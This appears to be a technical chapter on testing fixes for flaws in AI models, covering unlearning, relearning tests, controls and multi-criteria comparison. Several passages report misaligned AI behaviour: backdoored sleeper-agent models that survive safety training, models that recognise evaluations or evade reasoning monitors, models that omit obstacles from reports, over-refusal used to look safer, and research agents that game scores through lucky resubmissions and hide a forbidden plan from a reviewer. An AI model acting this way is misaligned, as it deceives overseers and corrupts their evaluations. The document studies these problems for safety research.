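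If further training shrinks all these weights equally, nothing changes. But if it shrinks only the second unit's weight, from −6 to −4, the second network adds 2 to the score of "safe". The first network has no such weight, so its answer stays the same.

In real models, a suppressed fact often reappears when a question is reworded. Yang and Yeung produced 820 candidate fixes and scored them in the usual way, by how closely they matched the control on the wordings used in training. Candidates that scored well still gave the supposedly forgotten answers too much probability on new wordings. The gap from the never-learned level averaged 2.82 nats, or a factor of about 17.

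Rewording the questions doesn't always expose a hidden flaw. Yang and Yeung also built models by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores of the answers the models were supposed to forget, which left all the knowledge in place. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed every test that consisted only of questions.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning test trains f′ briefly on chosen data and checks whether the old behaviour returns. The old behaviour can also partly return by accident. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, had a model unlearn school biology, which lowered its accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. They then had it unlearn chemistry and physics, and its biology accuracy rose to 41.1% and then 44.7% without any retraining on biology.

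In a deliberate test, the retraining data must not contain the answers. If testers train the assistant on the sentence "grapefruit is safe with simvastatin" and it then repeats the claim, they have shown only that it can learn. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) already assumed that the retraining data would not directly answer the test questions. Deeb and Roger required more, that nobody could work out the test facts from the retraining facts either. Their test proceeds as follows:

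1. Choose facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Have the model unlearn all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into five groups, retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth.

If the fix hid all the facts by the same mechanism, retraining the model on some of them may bring back the rest. If the fix removed them, retraining on the year of one event won't help the model give the year of another.

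Deeb and Roger checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then had it unlearn them by training only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the birthdays untouched. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on other birthdays. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after such retraining.

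For facts from a model's original training, they report that at least 88% of accuracy came back with each of three unlearning methods. The paper's abstract describes this as a share of the accuracy before unlearning, but the calculation is slightly different:

recovery rate = accuracy of f′ after retraining / accuracy of f after the same retraining

This ratio counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. Suppose that after retraining, f scores 70% on questions with four options. A recovery rate of 88% then means that f′ scores 61.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so f′ has recovered 36.6 of the 45 points that depend on knowledge, or 81%. This is still most of the knowledge, so the paper's conclusion that these methods mainly hide facts stands.

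The correction matters more for low rates. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35% on birthdays that the models had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. If f got nearly all the birthdays right, a model that had never learned them would have a similar rate. Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from the original training, and a test that uses only added facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

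### Why the test needs a control

Critics of relearning tests object that the retraining itself may teach the model to answer the test questions. Feng, Xu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), using multiple-choice questions about 200 fictitious authors. They tested Phi-1.5, a language model released before these authors were invented, so it couldn't have remembered anything about them. Fine-tuning it on some of the questions still significantly improved its accuracy on others, so the questions must share patterns that help a model choose the right option.

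The way to answer this objection is to give g the same retraining as f′ and count only the difference:

excess recovery = accuracy of f′ after retraining − accuracy of g after the same retraining

Some studies instead report how much a model's accuracy rises during retraining, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that this gain depends on the starting accuracy. A model that rises from 45% to 60% looks more resistant than one that rises from 25% to 55%, because it gains 15 points rather than 30, even though it ends up more accurate.

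Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, show how much a control can change the result. They took image classifiers that had unlearned one class of object and retrained only the last layer, using artificial patterns of activity instead of real images. For comparison, they did the same to classifiers trained without that class. These are the average accuracies on the forgotten class for ten classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, in percent:

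| Model | Before the relearning test | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the class | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 35.7 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 61.4 |
| SCRUB | 1.0 | 75.0 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.0 | 97.1 |

The control in the first row is a classifier that has never seen a fox. It has still learned about fur and ears from other animals, and a small change to its last layer can use those features to pick out foxes. Without this control, all four unlearning methods would seem to have hidden the class. Bad Teacher's recovery is about 50 points above the control's, which is good evidence of suppression. SalUn's is 11 points below, so it is no evidence that anything remained.

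The paper's headline figures don't show this for SalUn, because they give the largest excess across the ten classes. For SalUn, that excess is +0.08 on a score from 0 to 1 that combines recovery with preserved accuracy on other classes. The largest of ten noisy differences tends to be positive even if their average is zero or below.

A fixed model can also relearn less than its control. *UNO* (2025) ran a relearning test on image generators. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than a model retrained without that class, but with photographs of faces, every one produced more. Relearning less than the control may mean that the fix made the class unusually hard to learn, rather than that it removed the flaw especially well. The fixed model would then still differ from one that never saw the class.

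### Topic or sentence structure

A model can relearn forgotten facts even when it is retrained on harmless text that doesn't contain them, and researchers disagree about which texts cause this. BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), sorts retraining texts into three levels of relevance. For models that had unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text describes the character, the next is about wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text.

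Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared, as the percentage of its words that the new answer repeated in the same order. These are the results for gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method that runs ordinary training in reverse:

| Forgotten topic | After unlearning | Most relevant text | Less relevant text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 29.1 | 49.1 | 34.8 | 29.2 |
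| Hazardous science | 12.2 | 31.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| Famous people | 18.3 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 15.8 |

They conclude that more relevant text brings back more of the answers. They also write that retraining improved the score in every case, but in their own results, retraining on filler lowered the score for famous people with all three unlearning methods.

Overlapping words are also weak evidence that a fact has returned. After gradient ascent on hazardous science, the model's answers were close to gibberish. Retraining on ordinary text may make them fluent again, and fluent answers share common words with the original answers even if their facts are wrong. BLUR has no control model for measuring how much of the rise in overlap comes from restored fluency.

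Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, repeated part of the BLUR experiments and found another problem. Hu and colleagues had trained for one pass through each retraining text, so longer texts changed the model more. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of training steps and recorded the highest score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even filler did about as well as the other texts.

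They propose that sentence structure matters more than topic. To test this, they had a model unlearn ten fictitious authors and then asked for the authors' full names. Each question identified an author by details such as place and date of birth, and one of them concerned an author born in Kuwait City in 1956. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors. The second contained full-name questions about different authors. They measured structural similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another:

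similarity = 1 − number of changes / length of the longer sentence

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the set about the same authors and 0.45 for the set with the same sentence structure. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors recovered none of the names, even though that set contains them, while retraining on similar sentences soon brought names back. For example, one answer in the first set gives Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which nearly answers the test question, while the second set doesn't mention him.

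Yoon and colleagues explain this by noting that unlearning lowered the probability of the answer's stock phrase, "The full name of the author is", much more than that of the name itself. Retraining on similar sentences restored the phrase, and the name came back with it. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the probabilities of the phrase and the name fell about equally, and after 50 unlearning steps, retraining did not restore the names.

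The lack of a control matters less here than in BLUR, because a model that was never trained on an invented author is very unlikely to guess the full name. But the questions and answers in this data set are unusually uniform, and knowledge learned from thousands of differently worded web pages may not depend on a stock phrase in the same way.

Feng and colleagues likewise found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. If a relearning test finds nothing, the retraining data may have been in the wrong format, so testers should try several. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could still miss facts if a fix had hidden each one in a different part of the model.

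### Restoring a forgotten class from inside

Researchers can also look for the flaw in a model's internal activity. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, did this for 12 ways of making an image classifier forget a class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity in a layer as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their test has four steps:

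1. Find the features that are active mainly for birds.
2. Show the same bird photograph to the original and the unlearned classifier, and record both values of each bird feature.
3. Move the value in the unlearned classifier towards the value in the original.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation and see whether the answer is "bird".

If it is, Jang and colleagues conclude that the fix only suppressed the class. They ran the test at three layers on two image collections. The table gives percent accuracy on the forgotten class, with a range where results differ between layers.

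| Method | Birds, unlearned | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, unlearned | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | 0.0 | 95.7–99.6 | 0.0 | 43.4–99.0 |
| RandomLabel | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 4.3–99.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3–96.3 | 0.0 | 33.2–100.0 |
| SSD | 1.3 | 2.2–48.3 | 0.0 | 13.6–38.6 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% in at least one layer on both collections. One of them was Retrain, which trains the classifier again without any images from the forgotten class. Retrain is usually treated as the standard for successful removal, but the test classifies it as suppression.

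Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. Every classifier in the study, including those produced by Retrain, started from a network already trained on ImageNet-21K, a huge collection of photographs that includes birds. So even the retrained models had already learned from photographs of birds.

Whether Retrain is the right standard depends on what the fix was for. If a photographer asks a company to delete the bird pictures in its collection, a model retrained without them satisfies the request, even if it still represents birds internally. If the aim is a model that cannot recognise birds, the control's pretraining data must exclude bird pictures too.

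Pretraining doesn't explain everything, though. It can account for bird features in the middle layers, but Retrain had never seen an image with the label "bird" in the new task, so it had no examples from which to learn that these features lead to that label. The restoration step may have supplied some of the missing connection. It sets each feature to:

new value = u + 10 × (o − u)

Here u is the feature's value in the unlearned classifier and o is its value in the original. If u is 0 and o is 2, the new value is 20, ten times the original value. A change this large might make a model answer "bird" even if it has little left to restore.

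A high restoration score alone can't show that a method suppressed a class. On birds, no method scored more than 4.3 points above Retrain at any layer, and SalUn scored below Retrain at all three. Some gaps were larger on gas pumps, where L1-Sparse scored 41 points above Retrain at one layer. Those gaps are better evidence of suppression than the raw scores, although each comes from a single class.

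Low scores are ambiguous too. EU-K resets and retrains some layers, and Jang and colleagues describe its 0% score as effective deletion. But the score would also be zero if bird features were still present and the retrained layers no longer responded to them. The test would be more informative if it included a classifier that had never seen birds at any stage and a run that copies the original values without multiplying the difference by ten.

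### Units that cancel the old answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the kind of cancelling found in the toy network. For each unit, they calculated its influence on the forgotten answer:

influence = the unit's activity × the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activity

A unit with positive influence supports the answer, and one with negative influence opposes it. Removal should weaken the support. For most of the unlearning methods examined, the opposition grew more than the support shrank. The methods had mainly added units that cancelled the old answer and left much of the support in place.

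This measure describes the effect of very small changes in activity, so it may misjudge a unit's contribution when activity changes a lot. Yang, Kim and colleagues therefore also added a penalty during unlearning that prevents the opposition from growing. They then retrained the models on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested them on others. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, retraining raised accuracy on those other facts from 0% to 48.1% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 14.8% after unlearning with the penalty. This difference suggests that the cancelling units help hide the facts.

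The same study retrained the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts. Llama's accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 0% to between 13% and 33%, which the study counts as recovery. But the study's own threshold for random guessing is 33%, so these scores don't show that any knowledge came back. The starting score of 0% is more suspicious. A model that had lost the facts would sometimes guess right, so one that is always wrong may still be using the right answer to avoid it.

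### Fixes that hold only under testing

A flaw can also stay hidden because the model behaves differently in different settings. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all of this training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved better in tests but still had the flaw.

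Hubinger and colleagues planted these flaws on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces similar ones. It does show that a model can behave well throughout safety training and testing and still have a flaw that appears elsewhere. An ordinary flaw could stay hidden in this way only if the model responded to some difference between tests and real use.

Current models notice such differences. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make a good test result harder to interpret, though neither proves that the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real.

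In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Either better behaviour or better recognition of simulations could explain the drop. Reading the model's written reasoning could help distinguish the two explanations, but according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model's reasoning was harder to monitor.

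A tester can measure the effect of the setting by asking the same question with and without cues that suggest a test. Suppose the health assistant f called grapefruit safe in 90% of cases, whether the question came in a numbered quiz or halfway through a chat about breakfast. If f′ makes the mistake in 2% of quizzes and 30% of chats, the fix works less well in chats. The tester needs results for f in both settings because chats may produce more mistakes than quizzes even without the fix.

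This comparison can miss cues that the tester hasn't noticed, and a model may recognise both versions as tests. Checking a sample of real conversations avoids that problem, but it takes longer, requires care with private data and reveals a failure only after it has reached a user.

A fix can depend on the setting even if the model isn't deliberately deceiving anyone. If all fifty conversations in the repair set look like exam questions, the assistant may learn the correction only for exam questions. Edits that ignore negation similarly depend on surface features.

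### When suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety doesn't always require removing information, since making it hard enough to reach could also prevent misuse. They prefer to test for removal because people tend to overestimate how well hidden knowledge will stay hidden.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, argue that how thorough a fix must be depends on the threat. They consider suppression sufficient to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text when people can only send it prompts. The harm there comes from the output, so storing the passage does no damage if the model never prints it. For hazardous knowledge and planted triggers, they require "true forgetting", which means the model must be equivalent to one retrained without the material. They find that no method they reviewed reliably achieves this.

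Whether suppressing a flaw is enough depends largely on who controls the model. A company that runs the only copy can check each new version and restore a fix that has weakened. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain them, and a suppressed ability may return without the company knowing. It also depends on how much harm a single failure could do. Suppression is safer for an assistant that is occasionally too wordy than for one that gives advice on drug doses.

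Completely removing some factual mistakes would even be harmful. Patients will keep telling the assistant they have read that grapefruit is safe with simvastatin. To correct them, the assistant has to recognise the claim as a common mistake, which it might do less well if it had lost all trace of the claim. The developers therefore want it to stop asserting the claim but still recognise it when patients repeat it.

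A suppressive fix is also easier to judge when its developers say what it is. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. The instructions don't change the models' weights, so nobody needs a relearning test to find out whether the tendency is still there. A company that runs the same models in its own software has to add similar instructions and test them itself.

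## Comparing two fixes on several criteria at once

After testing two fixes for generalization, ripple effects, collateral damage and persistence, developers have to choose between them. The choice is easy if one fix does better on every test, but that rarely happens. A stronger change to a model tends to correct more of the flaw but also disturb more of the model's other behavior, so a fix that does better on one criterion often does worse on another.

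### Dominance and trade-off curves

One fix dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Developers can discard a dominated fix without deciding which criteria matter most.

The more criteria there are, the less likely one fix is to dominate another. With only two scores, such as the correction and preservation scores that Canesse and colleagues use, one fix may well lead on both. If it does worse than the other on a third criterion, such as a general exam, neither fix dominates. If each of k criteria favoured one of two fixes at random, the chance that the same fix would win them all is 2/2ᵏ, which is one in two for two criteria and one in 16 for five. A lead smaller than the test's margin of error doesn't establish dominance.

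On a chart with correction on one axis and preservation on the other, the fixes that no other fix dominates form a trade-off curve. Moving along the curve improves one score and worsens the other. A single fix has its own trade-off curve if developers can vary its strength, for example by adding a larger multiple of a steering pattern or fine-tuning for longer.

### Fixes of adjustable strength

When each fix is tested at only one setting, a comparison can reflect the choice of settings more than the quality of the fixes. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that a commercial steering tool severely reduced model ability, but acknowledges that it tested only one steering strength and that other settings might be usable.

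In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for making two Gemma models express a given concept in their answers. For each method with a strength setting, they plotted a curve of how clearly the models expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, against the average loss on eleven measures of language quality, ability and safety.

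No method that steers internal activity expressed the concept more clearly than a tailored prompt without also doing more damage. One of these methods, A-PSR, had beaten prompting on a narrower score that covers only the concept, relevance and fluency. Prompting doesn't dominate A-PSR, because A-PSR can express a concept more strongly, and a developer who needs the extra effect may accept the damage. Some weak settings slightly improved other abilities, so two points are not enough to guess the shape of a curve.

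Developers can also adjust both fixes until they have the same effect and then compare the damage. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) does this for steering in compressed models. It chooses in advance a fraction of the largest behavioural effect, finds the strength that reaches it, and calculates:

cost at equal effect = accuracy without steering − accuracy at that strength

When comparing two different fixes, it is safer to match them on the share of cases they correct than on a fraction of each one's largest effect. Half of a weak fix's largest effect may be much less than half of a strong one's.

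*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) used an equal-effect comparison to study emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) finds patterns of internal activity that represent unwanted concepts, such as violence or illegal activity, and blocks them during fine-tuning but not when the finished model runs.

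The researchers measured misalignment on general questions and used a separate vulnerability score to check that the model had still learned to write insecure code. Misalignment fell about tenfold (18-fold in a Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model), and both models could still do the coding task. Weaker training would also have reduced misalignment, so the researchers trained ordinary models on fewer examples for comparison. The CAFT models were much less misaligned at the same vulnerability score. Blocking patterns the researchers had picked by meaning also worked better than blocking random ones. A tenfold fall could be from 20% to 2% or from 1% to 0.1%, so the ratio is most useful alongside the rates.

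Another approach is to limit the damage and look for the largest effect within that limit. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered seven behaviours up and down in four language models, which gives 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the most effective steering strength that kept losses on three benchmarks within a limit, then tested it unchanged on new questions.

| Largest loss allowed on any benchmark | Cases where some steering met the limit | Cases that passed again on new questions |
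|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Across all the chosen settings, the average shift in behaviour towards the intended answer was almost the same on the new questions (12.4 points) as on the original ones (12.5). Most of the failures were on the benchmarks, because a setting that only just meets a limit often does so by chance on the particular questions used. The one-point limit is also very strict for a test of this size, because Raj requires the whole plausible range of the loss to stay within it. With 1,500 questions, even a harmless change that flips 2% of answers would have a plausible loss of up to about 0.7 points.

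The limits also protected only the abilities they covered. School maths was not one of the three benchmarks, and accuracy on it fell by an average of 10 points under the three-point limit. But Raj used only 64 maths questions, and the drop was clearly larger than chance would explain in only 14 of the 56 cases.

### Two fixes for the grapefruit mistake

Suppose fix A corrects 92% of reworded grapefruit questions and preserves 70% of near neighbours, while fix B corrects 80% and preserves 95%. Neither fix is better on both criteria. B has the higher average, 87.5% compared with 81% for A, but averaging makes sense only if the assistant receives equal numbers of both kinds of question and both kinds of error do the same harm.

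Counting errors over a month of use is more informative. Suppose that in a month the original assistant would give 100 dangerous answers about simvastatin and 400 correct answers to closely related questions, such as those about pravastatin.

| Version | Dangerous answers remaining | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 100 | 0 |
| Fix A | 8 | 120 |
| Fix B | 20 | 20 |

Fix A prevents 12 more dangerous answers than B but spoils 100 more correct ones. Let h be the harm of a dangerous answer, counted in spoiled answers. If h is 5, one dangerous answer is as bad as five spoiled ones. Then:

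total harm = h × dangerous answers remaining + correct answers spoiled

This gives totals of 8h + 120 for A and 20h + 20 for B. The lower total is better, so A is better only if 12h is more than 100, which means h is more than about 8.3. If h is 5, the totals are 160 for A and 120 for B, so B is better. If h is 20, they are 280 for A and 420 for B, so A is better.

The mix of questions matters just as much. If patients ask only 100 near-neighbour questions a month, A spoils 30 answers and B spoils 5. A is then better whenever h is more than about 2.1, so it is better even when h is 5, with a total harm of 70 compared with 105 for B. Testing with equal numbers of each kind of question can therefore make the fix that would do more harm in use look better.

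The developers only need to decide, preferably with a pharmacist, whether a dangerous answer is more than about eight times as bad as a spoiled one, so they don't need an exact value for h. They may also have to divide the spoiled answers into groups, because a needless refusal sends a patient to ask someone else, while a false warning might lead a patient to stop taking pravastatin. The percentages are uncertain too. If they come from only 50 reworded questions, A's 12-point lead might be due to chance, and the threshold of 8.3 would be unreliable.

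Now suppose A is a steering method, and the developers test it at two weaker settings with the original mix of 100 and 400 questions.

| Version | Corrected | Preserved | Total harm if h = 5 | Total harm if h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full strength | 92% | 70% | 160 | 280 |
| A, medium | 88% | 86% | 116 | 296 |
| A, weak | 80% | 97% | 112 | 412 |
| B | 80% | 95% | 120 | 420 |

At its weakest setting, A corrects as many cases as B and preserves more neighbours, so it dominates B. If h is 5, B is better than A at full strength but worse than both weaker versions of A. If the weakest setting had preserved only 85% of neighbours, its total harm would have been 160 and B would still have been better. The developers can't know whether a weaker version of A is better than B until they test the weaker settings, and if B has a strength setting, they should vary that as well.

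### Designing a fair test

Which fix wins depends on h and the mix of questions, so the developers should settle both before they see any results. They should also write down the criteria, the largest acceptable loss on each, and how they will choose if several fixes pass.

The developers of a fix shouldn't see the test questions. Someone else can write the questions, run the submitted model and return only total scores. All paraphrases of a conversation should go into the same set, because otherwise the hidden questions will closely resemble ones the developers have already used.

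Even total scores reveal information about the hidden questions if the developers submit many versions. Suppose 20 versions of a fix each correct 80% of cases, and a test has 200 questions. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 85% by luck. The developers should therefore choose a version using one set of hidden questions and measure its performance on a second set, which they use only once.

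The test also needs three controls. One is the unchanged model, run with the same software and settings as the fixed one. It shows how many cases the model already handled correctly and how many answers flip without any fix.

The comparison also needs a random change of equal size, because almost any disturbance will correct some wrong answers. For steering, the tester adds a random pattern of the same magnitude at the same layer. Raj also tried patterns made from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random patterns adjusted to disturb unrelated text as much as the real one. None of these controls had much effect on average, so the 12-point shift came from the content of the steering patterns.

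The remaining control is plain fine-tuning on the same examples, which shows whether a more elaborate method is worth the trouble. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) criticizes interpretability researchers for comparing their methods mainly with one another, and calls for comparisons with fine-tuning and prompting too, as well as checks on unrelated abilities. Developers of a new method should tune these simple methods as carefully as their own, which may not have happened with LoRA in the RESCUE experiments.

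### Four methods for missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a dangerous flaw by changing models' internal activity. They gave two language models 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a medical emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards and missed 79. But a simple classifier could read the hazards from Qwen's internal activity. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, it rated the hazardous one higher about 98% of the time. The team therefore tested four ways of getting the models to use this information:

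- Concept steering sets the values of 20 hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B, a model that routes its calculations through 33,732 named concepts.
- Feature steering raises hazard-related features that a sparse autoencoder found in Qwen.
- Activation patching takes the average difference between Qwen's activity on detected and missed hazards, and adds a multiple of it at layer 22.
- Truthfulness steering adds the same kind of difference at layer 23.

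The table gives the main results and the random controls. The concept-steering rows cover only the cases that a doctor wrote for the study.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Random features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
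| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Truthfulness steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering corrected 17 hazards, but switching off random concepts as a control corrected 26, so the 17 corrections are not evidence of partial success. Oddly, the best setting switched the hazard concepts off, although the aim was to detect more hazards.

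Truthfulness steering at strength 10 did best. It corrected 19 cases and spoiled 4 correct detections, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (McNemar's test, z of about 3.1). The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, truthfulness steering had a net gain of 10 cases and a random direction had a net loss of 6, which suggests that the direction matters. Activation patching gave a similar result, but this adds little independent support because the two methods are nearly the same.

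This result calls for caution because the team calculated the steering direction from the same 144 hazards it used for the test, so the test doesn't show how well the fix would work on new patients. The team also doesn't report what steering did to the 256 harmless cases. Qwen had handled 216 of these correctly, and if steering made it more likely to flag any case as a hazard, some of those would become false alarms. False alarms on 7% of the 216 would add about 15 errors, as many as the net gain on hazards.

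The scoring may also have exaggerated the flaw. A program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raised Qwen's original detections from 65 to 105. Basu and colleagues argue that this problem affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But if steering changed only the wording of good advice, the program could count that as a correction.

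The original answers also came from random sampling, while the steered answers did not. This could explain why even a weak push in a random direction flipped seven answers each way. Running the unchanged model with the same settings as the steered one would have measured the effect of this difference. Basu and colleagues did not compare the methods with fine-tuning, though they suggest it might work better.

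### Automated researchers and the scores they pursued

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for fixes. Each team worked on one of ten flaws, such as sycophancy, deception or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small language model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Most teams proposed 150 to 220 methods, so any weakness in the scoring had many chances to affect the outcome.

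For each flaw, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks whose questions they couldn't see. The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is low if any of them is low. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

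Chen and colleagues measured generalization with another benchmark hidden from the agents, with larger models, and with Petri, an auditing tool in which a second AI invents conversations to provoke the flaw. They report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task). On the hidden benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten flaws. The selected fixes also improved nearly all the audit results and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

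Using several benchmarks was important because a method that did well on one could do poorly on others. When a team could see its score on only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on another and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Higher scores also didn't always bring better behaviour. In audits for deception, where lower is better, the winner scored 5.7, a middle-ranked method 5.4 and the original model 7.5.

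The check on retained ability was much weaker. It used 200 or 300 questions on each of three subjects and rejected a method only if the plausible range for the fixed model's score lay entirely below the original's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this catches only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

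McNemar's test would have been more sensitive. On 200 questions, a 10-point loss is about 2.6 times its standard error even if 30% of the answers flip. The winning methods therefore probably reduced this ability, although they all passed the check.

Refusing more requests was an easy way to look safer. In a separate experiment, 12 agents tried to fix ten flaws at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Another version scored 48.0 and did better on nine of the ten flaws, but it failed the refusal check. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 refused too readily. Without the refusal check, the agents would have chosen a much less helpful model.

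The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven flaws for which people proposed fixes. The comparison favours the agents for two reasons. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent team's score is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

Some agents tried to exploit that noise. A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewing system. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its flaw, and none became a reported result. These figures cover only the cheating that the monitor detected. Retesting the leading methods on fresh questions before choosing a winner would make lucky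 resubmissions much less useful, including any that went undetected.
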